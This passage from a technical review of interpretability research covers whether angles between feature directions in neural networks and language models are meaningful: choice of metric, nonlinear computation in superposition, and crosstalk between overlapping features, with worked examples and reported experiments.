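Gradient descent may have a similar effect even without a penalty. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) analyse a simplified part of next-word prediction in which each concept has one direction on the context side and another on the word side. These act as its write and read directions at the final layer. If all the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long, gradient descent moves the cosine between a concept's two directions towards 1. In simulations with three to seven concepts, this cosine averaged 0.97 to 0.99.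 In LLaMA-2, matching directions had higher cosines than non-matching ones, but lower than in the simulations. The closer each concept's two directions are, the better the cosine between two concepts' write directions reflects the virtual weight between them.

One could object that the angles are still facts about the particular model that training produced, even if equivalent versions of it have different angles. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that angles which vary between equivalent versions depend on the weights and the training procedure, not on the function the model computes. Researchers would need to find the same angles across several training runs before making a more general claim.

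### What a later layer does with an angle

Even where the architecture and training do fix the Euclidean angles, later layers may not use them. Suppose a later layer first multiplies the stream by R = [[1, 0], [0, 0.1]], which shrinks the second coordinate tenfold. The write directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are orthogonal in the stream, but R turns them into (0.6, 0.08) and (0.8, −0.06), which are only 12 degrees apart, so the two features look almost the same to this layer. Another layer with a different matrix could keep them well apart.

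An inner product has the general form uᵀGv, where G is a symmetric matrix called the metric. Dividing uᵀGv by the lengths that G assigns to u and v gives a cosine. In the Euclidean metric, G is the identity matrix. The layer above uses G = RᵀR, which weights the second coordinate a hundredth as much as the first. Calling two features orthogonal therefore requires specifying a metric, and there are at least four candidates.

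### Euclidean and whitened angles

The Euclidean metric requires no data or choices, and normalisation and weight decay both give it a special role. Its weakness, as just described, is that each later layer can stretch and shrink the space in its own way.

Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in all directions and have no correlations between coordinates. It amounts to choosing G = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The motivation is that a few directions with very large variance can otherwise dominate every comparison. Whitened angles also survive any invertible change of coordinates, because the covariance changes along with the vectors. After applying M, it becomes MΣMᵀ, and:

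(Mu)ᵀ(MΣMᵀ)⁻¹(Mv) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

This metric also converts a read direction r into a write direction, Σr. When r is a probe's weight vector, Σr is the activation pattern from Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments.

However, Σ depends on the choice of texts, and it describes the activations rather than how later layers use them. Whitening magnifies directions along which activations hardly vary, even if no later layer uses those directions. It can also make unrelated vectors nearly orthogonal, whether or not the model has learned to separate them.

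### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use the meanings of words to choose a metric. At its final layer, a language model takes the inner product of the activation vector λ with a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary, then turns these products into probabilities. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine which inner product to use between two word vectors.

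The average difference between paired word vectors, such as "queen" minus "king", represents a concept such as male–female. Two concepts are *causally separable* if they can vary independently. Male–female and English–French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English–French and English–Russian are not separable. A causal inner product is one that makes every pair of separable concepts orthogonal.

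This condition doesn't fully determine the metric. In d dimensions, a symmetric matrix has d(d+1)/2 free entries, while orthogonality imposes only d(d−1)/2 conditions. That leaves d free numbers, or 4,096 for LLaMA-2 7B. Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. They set the free numbers to 1 for convenience, which gives G = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the word vectors. Their causal inner product is thus whitening, applied to word vectors instead of activations.

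The resulting metric, the causal inner product, turns a concept's read direction into a write direction that should change that concept without changing any separable one. In LLaMA-2, adding the write direction for male–female raised the score of "queen" relative to "king" but barely changed the score of "King" relative to "king". Across 27 concepts, most separable pairs were nearly orthogonal under this metric. Ordinary cosines showed a roughly similar pattern in LLaMA-2 but failed to capture the concepts' meanings in Gemma-2B.

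The main problem for studying influence is that this metric is defined to make separable concepts orthogonal, so finding them orthogonal can't show that the network processes them separately. The method also covers only the final layer and concepts that pairs of single words can express. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, adds that the difference between two words' scores doesn't determine their probabilities. The difference between the scores of "king" and "King" can stay constant while the probabilities of both words change greatly, because those probabilities also depend on the scores of all the other words.

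### Metrics from the model's output

Park, Nief and colleagues instead treat two activation vectors as close if they lead to similar predictions. A small displacement δ at the final layer changes the predictions by about ½δᵀHδ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. H is the covariance of the word vectors, with each word weighted by its predicted probability. For write directions, the causal inner product amounts to using the same covariance with every word weighted equally, including words that have almost no chance of coming next.

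*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends this metric to earlier layers. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in an earlier layer's activations changes the final ones. The metric at that layer is then G = JᵀHJ, which researchers call a pullback because it carries the output's metric backwards through the network. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) motivates this approach on the grounds that activations matter only through the outputs they lead to, so two activations that give the same output are equivalent, however far apart they are.

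In GPT-2 Small, the pullback metric was very different from the Euclidean metric. At every layer tested, its distance from the closest multiple of the identity was more than 97% of its own size. Its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that substantially affect the next-word prediction, was between 2% and 17% of the model's 768 dimensions, or about 15 to 130. A displacement in most other directions would hardly change the prediction.

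This metric is the closest of the four to what the network does, but it has several limits. It depends on the activation vector, so two features can be orthogonal on one input and not on another. It is accurate only for small displacements. It measures effects on the next word, but a feature may mainly affect later words. It also takes so much computation that Wang and colleagues had to approximate it within 50 dimensions for models with 8 billion parameters. Like any inner product, it is symmetric. A large value of uᵀGv indicates that two features change the prediction in similar ways, but not that either affects the other.

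In principle, angles measured with the causal inner product or the pullback metric survive any invertible change of coordinates, for the same reason whitened angles do. In practice, the pullback metric is zero or nearly zero in many directions, so it can't be inverted reliably. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* describes adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, and Wang and colleagues use a similar correction. The added term is a Euclidean metric, so the result again depends on the choice of coordinates, especially in directions that have little or no effect on the output.

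## Can the same directions support different nonlinear computations?

On a linear path, the product of one feature's write direction and another's read direction determines how the first affects the second. But every transformer layer also contains nonlinear steps, through which two features' joint effect can change from one logical function to another even if their write directions and virtual weights stay the same.

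### Three functions of two features

Let A and B be binary features, each either 0 or 1, with the orthogonal write directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). A layer has two neurons that both read along (1, 1), so each receives the sum s = A + B. The second neuron also has an offset of −1. Their outputs are ReLU(s) and ReLU(s − 1), and a later component combines these with weights of its own:

AND = ReLU(s − 1)

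OR = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

XOR = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1)

XOR, or "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of the two features is active. Switching A from 0 to 1 changes the three outputs as follows:

| Function | Effect of A with B off | Effect of A with B on | Average if B is on half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| OR | +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| XOR | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The angle between A and B is 90 degrees in every row, and the virtual weight from A to each neuron is 1. Only the two final weights differ. Under XOR, A's effect changes sign when B is active. Neither the angle nor A's average effect shows how A and B interact. The average effect is the same for AND and OR, and it is zero for XOR even though A changes the output on every input.

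Subtracting the first column of effects from the second gives the interaction between A and B, which is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. Any function of two binary features has the form c₀ + c₁A + c₂B + c₃AB, where c₃ is the interaction. Once a layer has computed AB, which is the same as AND, later components can therefore build all sixteen logical functions of A and B with linear weights.

### Regions in which the network is linear

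A flat boundary divides each ReLU neuron's input space into a side where the neuron is active and a side where it outputs zero. Together, the neurons divide the network's input space into regions called polytopes, and within each region the whole network is one linear map plus an offset.

In the XOR example, the gradient is (1, 1) where s is between 0 and 1, and (−1, −1) where s is above 1. The gradient formula for small changes is exact within each region, so it can fail only when an intervention crosses a boundary. If only A is active, steering it from strength 1 to 2 lowers the output from 1 to 0, although the activation vector still points in the same direction.

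Black, Sharkey and colleagues, who proposed this "polytope lens" for interpretability, point out that scaling the activations in one layer can change the direction of activations in later layers. In the example, the outputs of the two neurons go from (1, 0) to (2, 1), a turn of about 27 degrees. They argue that a direction has a reliable meaning only within some range, which the direction itself doesn't determine.

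Their experiments only partly supported the lens. In GPT-2 Small, grouping inputs by which neurons were on or off produced clusters with similar meanings, as they had predicted. But most of the directions they found by factorising the activations also had a single meaning across many regions. This is not very surprising, since the network usually applies similar linear maps in neighbouring regions, which differ in the state of just one neuron.

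### Computing with more features than neurons

The first example had as many neurons as features. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that networks can also compute on superposed features. They studied a small model that had to output the absolute value of each input, using |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out how one layer can compute the AND of every pair of features. Using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Their layer needs far fewer, provided that few features are active at once:

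1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1 and an offset of −1. The neuron is then active only if at least two features in its subset are active.
2. To read "A AND B", average the outputs of all neurons that are connected to both A and B.
3. If A and B are both active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1, so the average is at least 1.
4. If only one of them is active, a neuron in this group responds only if its subset happens to include some other active feature. If neither is active, it takes two others.

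For example, suppose each feature connects to 5% of 10,000 neurons, so that about 25 neurons connect to both A and B. If A is active with two unrelated features, the average output is about 0.1 instead of 0, because each unrelated feature connects to about 5% of these 25 neurons. If three unrelated features are active without A or B, the average output is about 0.007. A threshold at 0.5 removes errors of this size. But with A and twenty unrelated features active, the average error would be 1, as large as the signal.

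For a fixed tolerance and a fixed number of active features, the required width grows only as (log m)^8, where m is the number of features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that (log m)^8 is about 25 billion for a million features, so the result shows what is possible in principle but does not give a practical estimate.

If the inputs are themselves superposed, the layer must first read each feature approximately, using nearly orthogonal read directions. The read directions and the random connections each form a matrix, and the two can be multiplied into one, so a single layer is still enough. The width then grows roughly with the square root of m.

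*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) organises the connections by output instead. Each output gets its own random set of neurons, called an output channel, and both of its inputs connect to exactly that set. This works well for inputs that few outputs use, but inputs that many outputs use would create too much interference, so the paper handles those with a method closer to Hänni and colleagues'.

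Small errors can build up over many layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* reports that this made an earlier construction for running many small circuits inside one network fail, and presents a corrected version. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that reduce the errors, while Adler and Shavit read back all the outputs, write them in a new random code and apply a threshold. ReLUs can entirely remove small errors from values that should be 0 or 1. For example, 2 ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.75) turns every value below 0.25 into 0 and every value above 0.75 into 1.

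In the simplest version of Adler and Shavit's network, where each feature belongs to at most one AND, the write directions of the inputs are random and don't depend on which pairs the network combines. Combining different pairs requires different weights, but the angles between the input features stay the same.

Adler and Shavit also prove an upper limit with a counting argument. Specifying one ordered list of m′ ANDs among all the possible lists takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits, which the weights must store. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, a layer with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with n, so it is a poor guide to how many functions a network can compute on them.

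### Whether trained networks compute this way

Training may not produce any of these constructions. In 2025, Dan Braun and others trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The trained network did better than one that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing in superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an unintended feature of the set-up. The inputs entered along random, slightly overlapping directions, and a residual connection mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others. Without this mixing, the advantage disappeared. When they took a network trained with the mixing and continued training it without the mixing, its loss immediately returned to that of the simpler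 solution.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The fourth power favours spreading errors evenly. For example, errors of 0 and 1 add up to less than two errors of 0.8 when squared (1 against 1.28), but to more when raised to the fourth power (1 against 0.82).

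With squared error as the loss, the network again computed only half the inputs and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and the best baseline without shared neurons had 26 times its loss. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron was shared by ten to twelve inputs. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim copied the activations produced by one input onto the neurons used by another, the strongest output switched to that of the second input in every pair they tested. The network's outputs were consistently too small, with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. The smaller slope limits how much an active input affects the outputs of inactive ones.

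This is good evidence that a trained network can compute in superposition, but only on one task and with an unusual loss. Language models don't train on either of these losses. *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* describes a similar result for a network that has to report which inputs are active. The network behaves like a Bloom filter, a data structure that marks each stored item by switching on a few shared bits, but the network's mechanism is not yet fully explained.

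In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the all-pairs AND task, typically with 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons. The trained networks connected every neuron to every input, unlike the sparse connections of Hänni and colleagues. Each weight had one of two values, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs A and B, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to whether their weights from A and B are both positive (PP), positive and negative (PN), negative and positive (NP), or both negative (NN).

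If the other inputs are ignored and the offset is 0.05, A AND B equals 4 × (PP + NN − PN − NP), where each symbol stands for the output of one neuron in that group. The same neurons give A XOR B as 6.67 × (PN + NP − 2 NN). Newgas notes that the right combination produces any truth table. The trained layer is thus a larger version of the first example, in which the input directions and the neurons stay fixed and the final weights determine the function. However, each input had its own coordinate, so the network shared neurons between functions without having to read superposed features. With ten or more active inputs, training began to favour cruder solutions.

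A network may also contain functions that it never uses. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with *random* weights already makes every pairwise AND linearly readable. A probe that finds "A AND B" in a model's activations may therefore be detecting a by-product of random mixing.

### Attention

Attention heads combine features by multiplication. How strongly a head at token i attends to token j depends on a score h_iᵀSh_j, where h_i and h_j are the activations at the two tokens and S is the product of the head's query and key matrices, up to a scaling factor. If A is active at token i and B at token j, this pair of features contributes:

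a_A a_B (w_AᵀSw_B)

This form is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the activations at either token when those at the other are fixed. The network learns S, and the ordinary inner product of w_A and w_B gives the contribution for every pair of features only if S is a multiple of the identity matrix. If A and B have the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix S = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] gives a contribution of 1 when A is at the attending token and B is at the other, and 0 when they swap places. Changing the 1 in S to −1 makes A reduce attention to B, while the angle between their directions stays at 90 degrees.

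The head then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and moves information from each token in proportion to its weight. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each gets half the attention, and the head copies a feature C that only the second token carries. If B is active at the second token and A raises that token's score by 1, its share of the attention goes from 50% to 73%, and the amount of C copied rises in proportion. A doesn't change the amount copied if B is absent, because the scores stay the same, or if C is absent, because there is nothing to copy. A's effect therefore depends on both B and C, but not on the angle between A and C.

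### Effects that need three or more features

An AND of three features works in a similar way. With s = A + B + C, the neuron ReLU(s − 2) is active only if all three features are. If an input has none of them active, switching on any one or two leaves the output at 0, so testing only single features and pairs on such an input would miss the dependency.

The inner products between all pairs of feature directions fix their arrangement up to rotation and reflection, so measuring more angles adds nothing. These inner products do not determine the nonlinear function that the network applies to the features. Testing every group of features is rarely practical, because 1,000 features form about 166 million triples.

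In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) looked for group effects among single neurons in networks that have three or four neurons per layer and classify points by quadrant. The method moves the input to gradually suppress a group of neurons, and tests whether another neuron changes. In the trained networks, Bleher found groups of four neurons that jointly affected a fifth. But networks with random weights had group structures of comparable size, so finding such groups is not evidence that training produced them.

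### What the geometry does rule out

Fixed directions rule out some computations. If features A and B have the same write direction, every read direction gives the same reading for both, so no linear readout can distinguish them.

A nonlinear reader can sometimes separate two features that write along the same line if their vectors have different lengths. Suppose binary features A and B write 1 and 2 along that line. The sum h = A + 2B is then 0, 1, 2 or 3 for the four combinations, and ReLU(h − 1) − ReLU(h − 2) recovers B exactly. But if two combinations of features produce identical activations, no later computation on those activations can distinguish them. For example, if a third feature C has a write vector equal to the sum of A's and B's, C alone produces the same activation as A and B together.

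No linear reader can compute XOR either, whatever the angle between A and B. Its readings for both features active and for neither must add up to the same total as its readings for A alone and B alone, but XOR requires totals of 0 and 2. Adding a threshold does not help, because the readings for A alone and B alone would both have to exceed it while the other two stayed below, which would make the totals unequal.

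When there are more features than dimensions, the directions also limit how many features can be active at once. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) used the write directions alone to calculate how many features can be active before at least one can't be recovered by any linear reader with an offset. For 40 published matrices, mostly from SAEs, this limit was 4 to 40 active features lower than for the same number of random directions in the same dimension. The limit assumes the worst-case combination of activation strengths, so features may be easier to recover on typical inputs.

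A network may be unable to compute further with features even when each can be read linearly. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be linearly separable while no single MLP layer makes their AND linearly separable. In such cases, the gap between the readings for "present" and "absent" may be arbitrarily small, and the angle between the read directions gives no information about the gap's size.

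Geometry can reveal which features a layer combines if it is measured after the layer's weights are applied. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 neurons to detect whether both members of any of eight pairs of inputs were active. Each input had its own axis, so all angles between inputs were 90 degrees. Each column of the weight matrix is the direction the layer maps one input to, before the ReLU. The columns of paired inputs were nearly identical across the neurons that counted towards "true", while their weights tended to have opposite signs in the other neurons.

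Adler and colleagues then matched each column to the one whose absolute values correlated with it most closely. This recovered almost every pair once the network had enough training data to learn the task. The matching identifies which features are paired but not which operation the network computes on them, which they knew in advance. In the first example of this section, the columns for A and B are both (1, 1) whether the network computes AND, OR or XOR.

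Two solutions for the same function can also have similarities of opposite sign. *Computation in Superposition*, a post about networks that recognise the names of famous athletes, describes two such solutions. In the first, "Babe" and "Ruth" connect to the same three neurons with equal weights, so the cosine between their columns is 1. In the second, "Babe" adds 1 and "Ruth" subtracts 1, so the cosine is −1. Matching names cancel, and a pair of neurons responds only to mismatches. A trained network with six neurons used both methods.

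### Overlap as a code for combining features

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that overlap between write directions encodes how features combine, for example how "surprise" leads to joy with "birthday" but to anxiety with "diagnosis". Most researchers treat this overlap as a side effect of limited space.

To test this "dual encoding" hypothesis, Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on a middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. A second model then predicted the part of the activations that the SAE had missed, using weighted sums of the features' strengths and of the products of pairs of strengths. This reduced the error by 23%, but only 4.5% of that improvement came from the products, the part that could represent nonlinear combinations. Claflin acknowledges that much of the rest may be linear structure that a larger SAE would also have found.

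Training both models together reduced the error by 41% compared with an SAE alone, but the inner products between different features were similar to those in an ordinary SAE. The vectors' lengths showed a new pattern, falling into two groups, but this does not support a claim about angles. The product terms also use a separate set of learned vectors, so even a large contribution from them would not have shown that the write directions encode the combinations.

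Claflin's intervention is better evidence that nonlinear combinations exist. Changing one feature derived from the product terms shifted the scores of formal and emotional words non-additively (p = 0.027). But Claflin had picked this feature from 7,500 because it was the most sensitive to the same two properties, and the result comes from one layer of one model. A direct test of the hypothesis would measure the interaction (c₃ in the formula above) for many pairs of features and check whether the cosine between each pair's write directions predicts it.

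## When does overlap between features cause crosstalk?

Overlap between features can distort the readings of individual features, whether or not it also encodes how they combine. The size of this distortion, called crosstalk, depends on the read direction and on which features are active. A nonlinearity can remove some of it.

### The reading equation

A component that reads feature i along r_i receives the sum of all the features' strengths a_j, each multiplied by its virtual weight r_i·w_j. After an offset b_i and a ReLU, the output is:

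y_i = ReLU(a_i(r_i·w_i) + Σ_{j≠i} a_j(r_i·w_j) + b_i)

The term with a_i is the signal, and the sum over the other features is the crosstalk. If the component reads each feature along its own write direction, and these directions have length 1, the equation becomes:

y_i = ReLU(a_i + Σ_{j≠i} a_j(w_i·w_j) + b_i)

Every other feature now contributes its activity times its overlap with feature i. The table shows this for two features, A and B, each either absent or active at strength 1.

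| Active features | Correct reading of A | Overlap 0.3, no offset | Overlap 0.3, offset −0.3 | Overlap −1, no offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 0 |

As with neighbours in the toy network's pentagon, the offset of −0.3 removes B's false reading when only A is active, but it also lowers A's reading to 0.7. When both are active, A correctly reads 1. Multiplying the output by 1.43 would correct A's reading when it is active alone, but A would then read 1.43 when both are active.

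The offset therefore removes false readings of A but weakens true ones. With a single neighbour B, this gains little, because B may be active without A no more often than A is active without B. But if ten rare features each have an overlap of 0.3 with A, one of them is active without A about ten times as often as A is active alone. The offset then removes many false readings and weakens only a few true ones. Some false readings remain, because two neighbours active together still produce a reading of 0.3 after the offset.

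When features A and B point in opposite directions, their overlap is −1. They need no offset, because the ReLU turns B's contribution of −1 to A's readout into 0. Both readouts are correct when only one feature is active. When both features are active at the same strength, they cancel, and the activation vector is zero, as it is when neither is active. If A has strength 0.8 and B has strength 0.3, the readouts are 0.5 for A and 0 for B.

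A positive overlap can thus make an absent feature look present, while a negative overlap can only weaken or hide a feature that is present. Measures that square the overlap or take its absolute value cannot distinguish these two cases.

### One feature active, or both

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "alternating" interference, when only one of two features is active, from "simultaneous" interference, when both are. For rare features that activate independently, the frequency of alternating interference is roughly proportional to how often each feature is active, and the frequency of simultaneous interference is proportional to the square of that rate. If features A and B are each active on 1% of inputs, exactly one is active on 1.98% of inputs and both are active on 0.01%.

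If features A and B point in opposite directions, the ReLU removes the interference whenever only one of them is active, so errors remain only on the 0.01% of inputs that contain both. A model can therefore store two rare, unrelated features in one dimension with few errors. If A and B always appeared together, the same arrangement would fail on every input that contained them.

### Many small overlaps

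A large dictionary has many features with small overlaps, so the total overlap matters more than any single pair. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, estimates the resulting crosstalk. Suppose k other features are active at strength 1 and their directions in d-dimensional space are effectively random. Each overlap then has a standard deviation of 1/√d. The variances of the k contributions sum to k/d, so the typical (root-mean-square) crosstalk is √(k/d). With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.16.

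Crosstalk of 0.16, compared with a signal of 1, can still cause errors when a model reads many features. If a feature counts as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, an absent feature is misread as present when its crosstalk is more than 3.2 standard deviations above zero. This happens to about 1 in 1,500 absent features, or about 22 in a dictionary of 32,768. With 20 active features instead of 100, it would happen to almost none.

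The estimate can fail in several ways:

- **The contributions may line up.** Random contributions partly cancel, but if 100 overlaps of 1/64 all have the same sign, they add up to 1.56, ten times the estimate.
- **Strengths may differ.** The general form is √(Σa_j²/d), so one feature at strength 10 adds as much variance as 100 features at strength 1.
- **Training may arrange the directions better or worse than chance.** The lowest possible mean squared overlap for r directions is (r − d)/(d(r − 1)), which *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses in place of 1/d. With 8,192 features in 4,096 dimensions, the typical crosstalk from 100 active features falls from 0.16 to 0.11.
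- **Features may be active in groups.** If the features that occur together also have large overlaps, an average over all pairs understates the crosstalk. If training has kept them apart, the average overstates it.

*Emergent phases of superposition* sets the offset in its model to a negative multiple of the crosstalk's standard deviation, so the threshold rises as the crosstalk gets noisier. For rare, independent and equally important features, it finds that representing slightly more features than dimensions always lowers the loss, because the first few extra features add very little crosstalk.

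### Weighting overlap by use

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine overlap with how features are used. They define the effective interference between two features as:

overlap × co-activation frequency × magnitude

The effective interference between two features is the product of their overlap, frequency and magnitude. Frequency is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and magnitude is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. If two pairs have equal magnitudes, they can be compared by overlap times frequency. Suppose the first pair has an overlap of 0.1 and both its features are active on 20% of inputs, which gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the second has an overlap of 0.5 but a frequency of only 0.1%, the result is 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005. The first pair has 40 times the effective interference, although ranking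 by cosine would put the second pair first.

This is an average, so it can be low even when rare cases are severe. The second pair still interacts five times as strongly as the first on inputs where both of its features are active. Costa and Tolooshams therefore report the three factors separately as well as their product.

The squared length of a reconstructed activation vector is the sum of each feature's own squared length plus a cross-term for every pair of features. Effective interference is the average cross-term. Costa and Tolooshams call it constructive when positive and destructive when negative, but neither sign implies benefit or harm. The measure is zero on inputs where only one feature is active, so it doesn't detect the false readings in the "B only" row of the table unless they are strong enough to switch the other feature on.

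### Crosstalk inside sparse autoencoders

To see how training handles overlap, Costa and Tolooshams trained four kinds of SAE on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 16,384 features and a target of 40 active features per input. In the most restricted version, each feature used one unit vector as both its read and write direction, with no offsets. A reading then equals the feature's true strength only if the crosstalk from the other active features is zero. If those other features occur together in enough different proportions, their directions must all be orthogonal to the direction of the feature being read.

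As predicted, features that were often and strongly active together had overlaps concentrated near zero. Across the whole dictionary, however, squared overlap rose during training while squared effective interference fell from its peak, so someone tracking only cosines would have concluded that interference was getting worse.

Costa and Tolooshams then relaxed the restrictions one at a time. In theory, a feature's offset should cancel its average crosstalk on inputs where the feature is active. For example, if B has an overlap of 0.3 with A and is active at strength 1 on half of the inputs where A is active, A's offset should be −0.15. When they allowed offsets, the learned values closely matched the predictions, with an average gap of 0.04 to 0.05 for two kinds of SAE and 0.11 to 0.14 for the other two. When they instead allowed the lengths of the read directions to vary, features with positive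 average crosstalk tended to get shorter read directions, roughly as predicted.

With separate read and write directions, as in most SAEs, features that were often active together tended to have positively overlapping write directions, which can help reconstruction when features are correlated. But for these pairs, the dot product of one feature's read direction with the other's write direction (r_i·w_j) stayed close to zero, so there was little crosstalk. Constructive and destructive cross-terms together amounted to 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstruction.

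Unlike overlap, crosstalk from feature i to feature j can differ from crosstalk from j to i, because r_i·w_j need not equal r_j·w_i. An SAE's write directions alone therefore can't show how much crosstalk occurs in its encoder. They are even less informative about crosstalk in Pythia itself, because Pythia's later layers have their own read directions, separate from the SAE's.

### Interventions on nearly orthogonal features

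If overlap causes crosstalk in a language model, reducing it should make interventions on single features more precise. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Superposition Without Interference?*. They began with a theoretical upper limit on how much an intervention's effect on the output can differ from that of an ideal intervention, which changes only one feature. For a change of size δ, the part of this limit due to the intervention grows with δ² times the sum of the feature's squared overlaps. The proof assumes that the model reads each feature along its write direction. Because the limit is only an upper one, large overlaps allow large side effects but don't guarantee them.

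The experiment compared four versions of a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, one trained without a penalty on overlap and three with increasing penalties. Each was inserted after layer 13 of the language model's 26 layers, so that all information had to pass through it. Its write directions were then frozen while the language model around it was fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The penalty reduced overlap without lowering accuracy on school-level word problems.

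In each version, Miller and colleagues found 12 features for male first names. They took 30 word problems, put each of the 12 names into each problem, and replaced that name's feature with each of the 11 others, for 3,960 swaps in total. The new name appeared in the model's answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without one. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for aquariums, the model still solved the problem correctly but called the man Aquaman.

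The name rate shows that swaps succeeded more often, but not that they disturbed less. Two other measures address disturbance more directly: the share of the original answer's words that reappear in the same order after the swap, and the divergence between the SAE features used before and after it.

| Penalty on overlap | Share of original text kept | Divergence in features used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
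| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty gave slightly better results than none, but the two weaker penalties gave worse ones, even though they also reduced overlap. If overlap were the main cause of the disturbance, each increase in the penalty should have helped. The four versions differ in their name features and fine-tuned language models as well as their angles, so some of the improvement in the name rate could come from cleaner name features. The test is also fairly easy, since the arithmetic doesn't depend on the person's name.

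### Predicting errors from angles

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the angles between concept directions to predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong. They hypothesized that a model has trouble recovering two concepts from the same activation vector if their directions are close. To score a combination, they added up each direction's absolute cosines with the others, then divided the largest total by the number of directions. For two concepts, the score is half the absolute cosine between their directions.

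They first trained small transformers on SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice". The models saw between 4% and 80% of the possible commands during training and had to generalise to the rest. The models tended to be less accurate on commands with higher scores. In the 13 settings where accuracy was neither very low nor nearly perfect, the correlations between score and correctness were modest, from −0.04 to −0.28. In 11 of these settings, though, they were stronger than the correlations between correctness and how often the concepts appeared in training, separately or together.

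Lu and colleagues also compared 75 models that differed only in their random seed. If a model's angles carried information specific to that model, they should predict its errors better than the other 74 models' angles do. On average, a model's own angles ranked 42nd out of 75, where 75th is best and chance would give 38th. The difference from chance is statistically significant but small, so most of the predictive information was common to models trained on the same data.

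For Llama-3.2-3B, they used questions with two steps, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately, and compared its activations for the two separate steps. They measured how well the score ranked failures above successes using the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the failure rate for a random one. The score reached 0.873, compared with a failure rate of 0.784. Results for two other models were similar:

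| Model | Ranking by angles | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.836 | 0.786 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.699 | 0.603 |

In another task, the models had to recall facts in ten languages. Lu and colleagues compared the activations for the English version of each question with the directions along which text in the target language varies most. A score based on this comparison beat a random ranking in all ten languages for Llama-3.2-3B. For two other models, it did so in 19 of 20 model-language pairs, and the difference was significant in 18. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, which had substantial Chinese training data and may recall some facts without going through English.

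Activations for the two-step questions formed clusters by type of question, and the prediction worked only when Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's mean before computing angles. Without this step, the score ranked failures no better than chance (0.778), and its correlation with correctness changed from −0.21 to +0.18. Within each pair of clusters, closer directions were still associated with more errors, but differences between the clusters hid this when all the questions were pooled.

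These results make angles useful for finding hard cases, but they are weaker evidence that crosstalk causes the errors. Lu and colleagues did not change any angles to see whether the errors changed. Their vectors for the language models are mostly whole activations rather than the write directions of single features. Two steps with similar activations may be hard to combine for some other reason, such as being about similar things. The score also treats positive and negative overlaps alike, although the reading equation predicts different errors for them.

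### Adversarial examples

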